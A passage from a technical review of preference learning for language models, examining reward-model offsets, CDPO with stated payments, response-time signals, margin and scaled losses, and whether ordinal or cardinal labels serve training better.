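A reward model also has limited capacity, and learning how good each prompt's responses are overall (the offset) can leave less of it for learning to order them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models trained on the offset as well as the differences were slightly worse at ordering responses. GRPO subtracts the offset, so a developer who uses it would get no benefit in return for the worse ordering. A developer who wants to set a threshold needs the offset and may find the slightly worse ordering acceptable.

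The policy's ability matters too. If the policy often succeeds, or if the groups are large, most groups already contain a good response and GRPO can identify it by comparison. This is consistent with GRPO nearly catching up when Nie and colleagues doubled the group size, although they also changed other settings. When the same researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B with the fixed baseline and groups of four, its accuracy was 17.4% both before and after 200 steps. On most prompts this model almost never produced a correct answer, so penalising its failures spread probability over many other responses, nearly all of them also wrong. Such a model first needs help producing good responses, such as easier problems, worked solutions or hints in the prompt.

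## Whether preference strength can be measured and used

People can report how strongly they prefer one response to another, and their reports contain usable information. It is less certain that these reports measure importance, which a developer needs to know when improving responses to one prompt makes responses to another worse. Training on reported strength has sometimes helped, but the largest gain came from simulated preferences.

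### Choice frequency and importance

The Bradley–Terry model estimates preference strength from how often people choose one response over another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, it therefore gives a spelling error and a dangerous medical error the same weight, because raters reject both equally often. A developer might accept a thousand spelling errors to avoid one dangerous answer, but asking more raters which response is better would not reveal this.

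Raters disagree when they find two responses nearly equal, but also when their tastes differ or when some overlook a flaw. A medical error could look like a smaller problem than a misspelt word, because raters without medical training may miss the error, while nearly everyone notices the misspelling.

How often people prefer a response is still related to how strongly they say they prefer it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people judge each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The test held out one rater at a time and kept only pairs where the others agreed on the winner. The held-out rater agreed more often when the others had reported stronger preferences. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equally large.

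### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure preference strength directly, Whitfill and Slocum collected CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of over 25,000 judgements on response pairs from HH and Chatbot Arena. Five paid annotators ranked the two responses to each prompt, then entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. For part of the dataset, the annotators gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and valued other improvements relative to it.

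Money has units of equal size and can be compared across prompts, unlike a rating scale, on which 5 out of 5 does not mean five times as good as 1. In a pair with a high value (6.34), the preferred response explains common data structures and the other contains only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explain what "nuclear family" means, and the preferred one is more formal and informative.

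Whitfill and Slocum train on these values with a variant of DPO that they call CDPO. With w for the stated payment and m as defined earlier:

CDPO loss = (β × (m(y⁺) − m(y⁻)) − w)²

Unlike DPO, CDPO stops widening the gap between the two responses once it reaches w. If an annotator would pay nothing for the better response, the ideal policy leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged.

The paper uses the payments to argue that Bradley–Terry measures strength poorly, but its two statistical checks are weaker than the medical example. The first check found that the payments are more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry uses a logistic curve for the chance of choosing a response at a given gap, and doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair. The second found that CDPO predicted payments on unseen pairs with 56% less squared error than DPO, which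 shows that the payments are not pure noise. But CDPO was trained to minimise that error and DPO was not, so a fairer test would compare how well each model's gaps correlate with the payments.

### Training on stated payments

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments. The first used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to judge which model they preferred overall. Training could adjust only the mix of the two models. If each model gives one fixed response per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, while CDPO favours the one whose wins have the larger total price. For example, if one model wins once by $10 and the other wins twice by $1 each time, DPO favours the second model and CDPO favours the first.

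CDPO favoured the model that the annotator preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO, counting either choice as right when the annotator was indifferent. The difference of about 7 points has a standard error of 1.4 points. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The annotator was indifferent in 12 of these, and in the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is direct evidence that payments for single improvements provide some information about which model people want. However, an annotator who has just priced three differences might add up the prices to reach an overall verdict, and the two would then agree even if the prices measured nothing important. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the result.

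The second experiment replaced the annotators with a reward model. CDPO received the exact difference between the two responses' rewards, while DPO received only which response scored higher. Both methods trained a Mistral-7B model on a large set of response pairs, and the same reward model then graded the results. CDPO's improvement over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO had improved more after 2,000 steps than DPO had after 14,000. Its advantage came from pairs with medium and large reward differences.

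The result suggests how much error-free strength information could help. Some of the gain may also come from CDPO's finite targets. A comparison with a method that uses the same finite target for every pair, such as IPO, could have isolated that effect. Exact differences do not always help. REBEL, which uses the same kind of regression, did worse than DPO in the programming experiment by Matrenok and colleagues.

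The third experiment used the same training procedure with the real payments. Every row of the table except the last gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which the trained model favoured the annotator's preferred response.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
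| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

As the theory predicts, CDPO is less accurate than DPO on style and more accurate on substance. The importance ratings are a useful check because they come from a model that did not supply the payments. But both methods do worse than chance on substantive pairs, and the style scores of exactly two thirds and five ninths suggest that there were few pairs. CDPO won 55% more Arena-Hard comparisons than DPO, but the gain is only 2.1 points, and the paper gives no error bars.

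The results also depend heavily on β, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response on 65% of pairs and DPO on 50%, while at 0.25 both did so on only 34%. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at all three settings, but a measure that varies this much with β can't support precise conclusions. The methods scored within 0.4 points of each other on three standard tests, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

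### What a stated payment measures

The annotators never paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics to argue that real and hypothetical payments usually do not differ greatly. If people overstated every payment by the same factor, rescaling would remove the error. Rescaling would not help if they overstated their concern for accuracy but not for style, which they might do because they can say that accuracy is worth a lot without having to pay for it. This would push training towards substance, a change that the third experiment counts as a success.

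A payment also depends on what the annotator notices, so someone who misses a medical error will not pay to correct it. The payment measures the value to the person paying, so someone who wanted instructions for hurting others might pay a lot for them.

Money is also worth more to people who have less of it. A student and a surgeon might benefit equally from a better answer, but the student would probably offer less. The proof that CDPO finds the best policy assumes that each extra dollar is always worth the same.

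Whitfill and Slocum put annotators on a common scale by dividing each person's payments by the standard deviation of those payments. Suppose one annotator offers $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements, and another offers $10, $20 and $30. After the division, both have values of about 1.2, 2.4 and 3.7. The second annotator may be richer, or may care ten times as much about the answers. The division removes differences in how strongly people care along with differences in wealth.

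The paper justifies the division with its theorem about rescaling rewards, but the theorem allows only one multiplier for all prompts, and the division uses five, one per annotator. Each training pair had only one annotator, so the division changes how much one annotator's prompts count relative to another's. If one annotator had judged most of the medical questions, the division would have shrunk the rewards for those questions.

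This may still be the best available correction for a developer who treats annotators' judgments as imperfect measurements of a single standard, which is the kind of developer Whitfill and Slocum have in mind. It is much less suitable if the annotators are users whose own interests are at stake.

### Response times

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, and recording how long a rater takes requires almost no effort. The *drift-diffusion model*, from psychology, describes a choice as a build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed v, the difference in utility between the two responses, and the person chooses once it has moved a distance b in either direction. The chance of choosing the better response is σ(2bv), so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore time. The average time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), which is close to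 b/v for strong preferences. The table gives examples with b equal to 1.

| Difference in utility, v | Chance of choosing the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

Doubling the preference strength v from 3 to 6 barely changes the choices but halves the average response time. Response times can therefore distinguish strong preferences from each other when choice frequencies are all close to 100%.

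Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate a population's average difference in utility, which cannot be recovered from pooled choices alone. They weight each choice by a function of its response time and prove that the average of the weighted choices converges to this difference, even if every rater is anonymous and makes a single choice. They tested the method on simulated data and on an experiment in which people chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, but not on language-model responses. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

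The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. If one rater's boundary is twice as high as another's and both have a v of 1, the more cautious rater takes about 2.5 times as long, and the method would estimate a weaker preference for that rater. In the medical example, a rater may also spot a spelling error in a second but need several minutes to find a dangerous dose, so the spelling error would appear to matter more.

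In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared response times with other signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements of each response pair from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. For response times and stated strength, they ranked each preference only against others from the same rater, to avoid comparing fast raters with slow ones. They then trained reward models to score the two responses further apart when the preference ranked as stronger. In simulations, this method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61–83% as much data.

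Using real response times did not help, perhaps because raters also had to enter categories and justifications. Using stated preference strength, recorded as "slight" or "clear", raised the score on a reward-model benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points.

This result favours choice frequency over reported strength, but only on a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the right winner. Agreement shows which labels to trust, so using it could improve that score without capturing which improvements matter most. Measuring choice frequency also takes four judgements per pair, whereas a strength label takes one.

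### Losses that use strength

DPO uses the same β for every pair, which, as *MixDPO* (2026) points out, treats every label as equally decisive. The simplest ways to use strength labels are to demand a wider gap for stronger preferences, as Meta did for Llama 2, or to give them more weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared Meta's margin loss with a scaled loss, using human labels with m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

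scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

When the two responses have equal scores, the margin loss pushes them apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.73 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one. For the scaled loss, the magnitudes are 0.5 and 1.5, so the strong preference has three times the influence, as if it appeared three times in the data. Unlike CDPO, neither loss sets a finite target for the score gap. Both assume that the steps on the preference scale are equal.

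Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and measured how often they picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard test. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. A model trained to predict individual helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, so training on ratings was no worse than training on comparisons. When they trained a chat model with the DPO versions of the three losses, the strength labels made no measurable difference on Arena-Hard, where the scores were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points.

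Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numerical scales by asking raters which of two preferences is stronger. The two preferences can concern different prompts, so a rater could say that correcting a medical answer matters more than correcting a spelling error, which ordinary comparison labels cannot express. Training then requires a larger reward gap for the stronger preference than for the weaker one.

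The researchers generated these labels from scores that language models had given to UltraFeedback responses, then trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model judged how often each version's responses beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Method | Accuracy at predicting which response wins | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
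| Margin equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss scaled by the score gap | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Comparing preferences, with every pair represented equally | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Comparing preferences, with pairs matched at random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The method that best predicted winners did not produce the best chat model. Chittepu and colleagues found that this method gained accuracy on weak preferences but lost some on strong ones. Random matching gives strong preferences more influence, because training widens the gap only for the stronger preference in each match. An accuracy score that counts all pairs equally can therefore favour a method that produces a worse chat model.

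The margin loss did better than the scaled loss here, but Wang and colleagues found the reverse for reward models, so it is unclear which is better. Training on comparisons of preference strength also slightly outperformed training on the score gaps themselves. The comparisons came from those gaps and contain no extra information, so at least part of the gain must come from the form of the training. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini judged directly which preferences were stronger, and the win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins based on the original scores. None of these experiments has yet used human judgments of which preferences are stronger.

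### Inferring strength without asking for it

Some methods use preference strength in the loss without collecting it from raters. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trains several reward models on ordinary comparisons and uses their average reward gap as a margin. The margin improved accuracy across the whole dataset but helped little on the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, where the difference was already obvious. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) combines the two approaches, taking its margins from numerical ratings for some tasks and from a classifier's probabilities for others.

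Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, train reward models to judge how well a chatbot plays a fictional character. Their margin compares how likely the reward model, used as a text generator, finds each response:

margin = log-probability of the preferred response − log-probability of the rejected one

The preferred response therefore gets a large margin when the model would have been much more likely to write it. The complete method, which also adds new training data, ranked responses 13% better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But the margin measures confidence rather than importance. As written, it is also a sum over the words of a response, so a rejected response can get a larger margin just by being long.

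Inferred margins may help a reward model ignore unreliable labels or generalise to new responses. But they cannot recover a particular developer's priorities, because two developers who give identical labels would get identical margins. A language model can draw on outside knowledge, and will usually rate a wrong dose as more serious than a typo. A developer who relies on these ratings is adopting the model's ranking of importance and still needs a way to check it.

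### The case for ordinal labels

Supporters of ordinal labels argue that they are quicker to give, more consistent and harder to exaggerate. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the first two claims in seven online experiments with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give every item a number or to pick the larger item in each pair. To compare accuracy, they converted the numbers into choices between the same kinds of pairs. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" in those two tasks means disagreement between people.

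| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
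| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People finished the comparison version faster in every task, but it required about half as many answers, because ten photographs make five pairs. Estimating an age took about 7.0 seconds, and choosing the older of two people took about 6.2. Comparing was clearly faster per answer only for spelling mistakes and distances, and it was slower for taglines. Adding strength to a comparison takes less time than scoring each response. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported that stating a payment added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair.

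The evidence on accuracy is stronger, since comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in all seven tasks. But a score contains more information than a choice, so Shah and colleagues analysed which method gives better final estimates. Under a standard statistical model, as data accumulate, the errors in both methods' estimates shrink at the same rate, so the better method depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring this noise in a small trial with known answers.

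Scoring and comparing may also lead people to judge different things. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed most of these experiments and found that direct comparisons differed most from scores converted into comparisons on the more subjective tasks. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found the same kind of conflict for language-model responses. In one example, people who ranked two responses chose the denser one and called the other dull, but other people who rated the responses gave the dull one higher ratings.

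Comparisons are not very consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. "Slightly better" judgements were less consistent than "much better" ones, so the researchers tested their models only on "much better" judgements. Researchers can therefore use strength labels to decide which comparisons to trust. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels reflect no real preference, and that a person's consistency is a sign of how strong their preference is.

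Strength labels are noisy too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between raters on both the winner and the strength was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs that remained in dispute or had no clear winner. Much of this rise was automatic, because the filtering removed disagreements.

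Another common argument for rankings is that people use rating scales differently, so one reviewer's 7 may be another's 4. Scores can still help, even when the scales are unknown. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers two reviewers who each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Rankings are useless here because nobody sees both papers. But if scores run from 0 to 1 and each reviewer would score the better paper higher, we can use the scores to find the better paper more often than by guessing. We pick the higher-scoring paper with probability ½ plus half the gap between the scores, and the other paper otherwise.

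Suppose reviewer 1 would score the better paper 0.3 and the worse one 0.1, while reviewer 2 would give them 0.9 and 0.8. If reviewer 1 gets the better paper, the scores are 0.3 and 0.8, and we pick the better paper 25% of the time. If reviewer 2 gets it, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and we pick it 90% of the time. The average is 57.5%, which beats guessing. Averaging over the two assignments cancels the difference between the reviewers' scales and leaves each reviewer's preference for the better paper. The advantage is small, though, and noise in a judge's scores can easily outweigh it, as RLRR's gains from replacing scores with ranks suggest.

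None of these experiments tested whether people exaggerate on purpose. Ordinal labels limit exaggeration because a rater can give a false answer but can't make it count more than once. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators had little reason to inflate their payments, since they earned an hourly wage and a bonus for agreeing with one another. If users had a stake in the model, dividing by the standard deviation would stop them from gaining influence by inflating every payment by the same factor, but not by inflating just one. A user who offered $1,000 for one improvement and $1 for each of 99 others would give the first a value of about 10 after the division, and each of the others about 0.01. A fixed budget, which Whitfill and Slocum suggest testing in future work, would limit this because money spent on one improvement couldn't be spent on the others.
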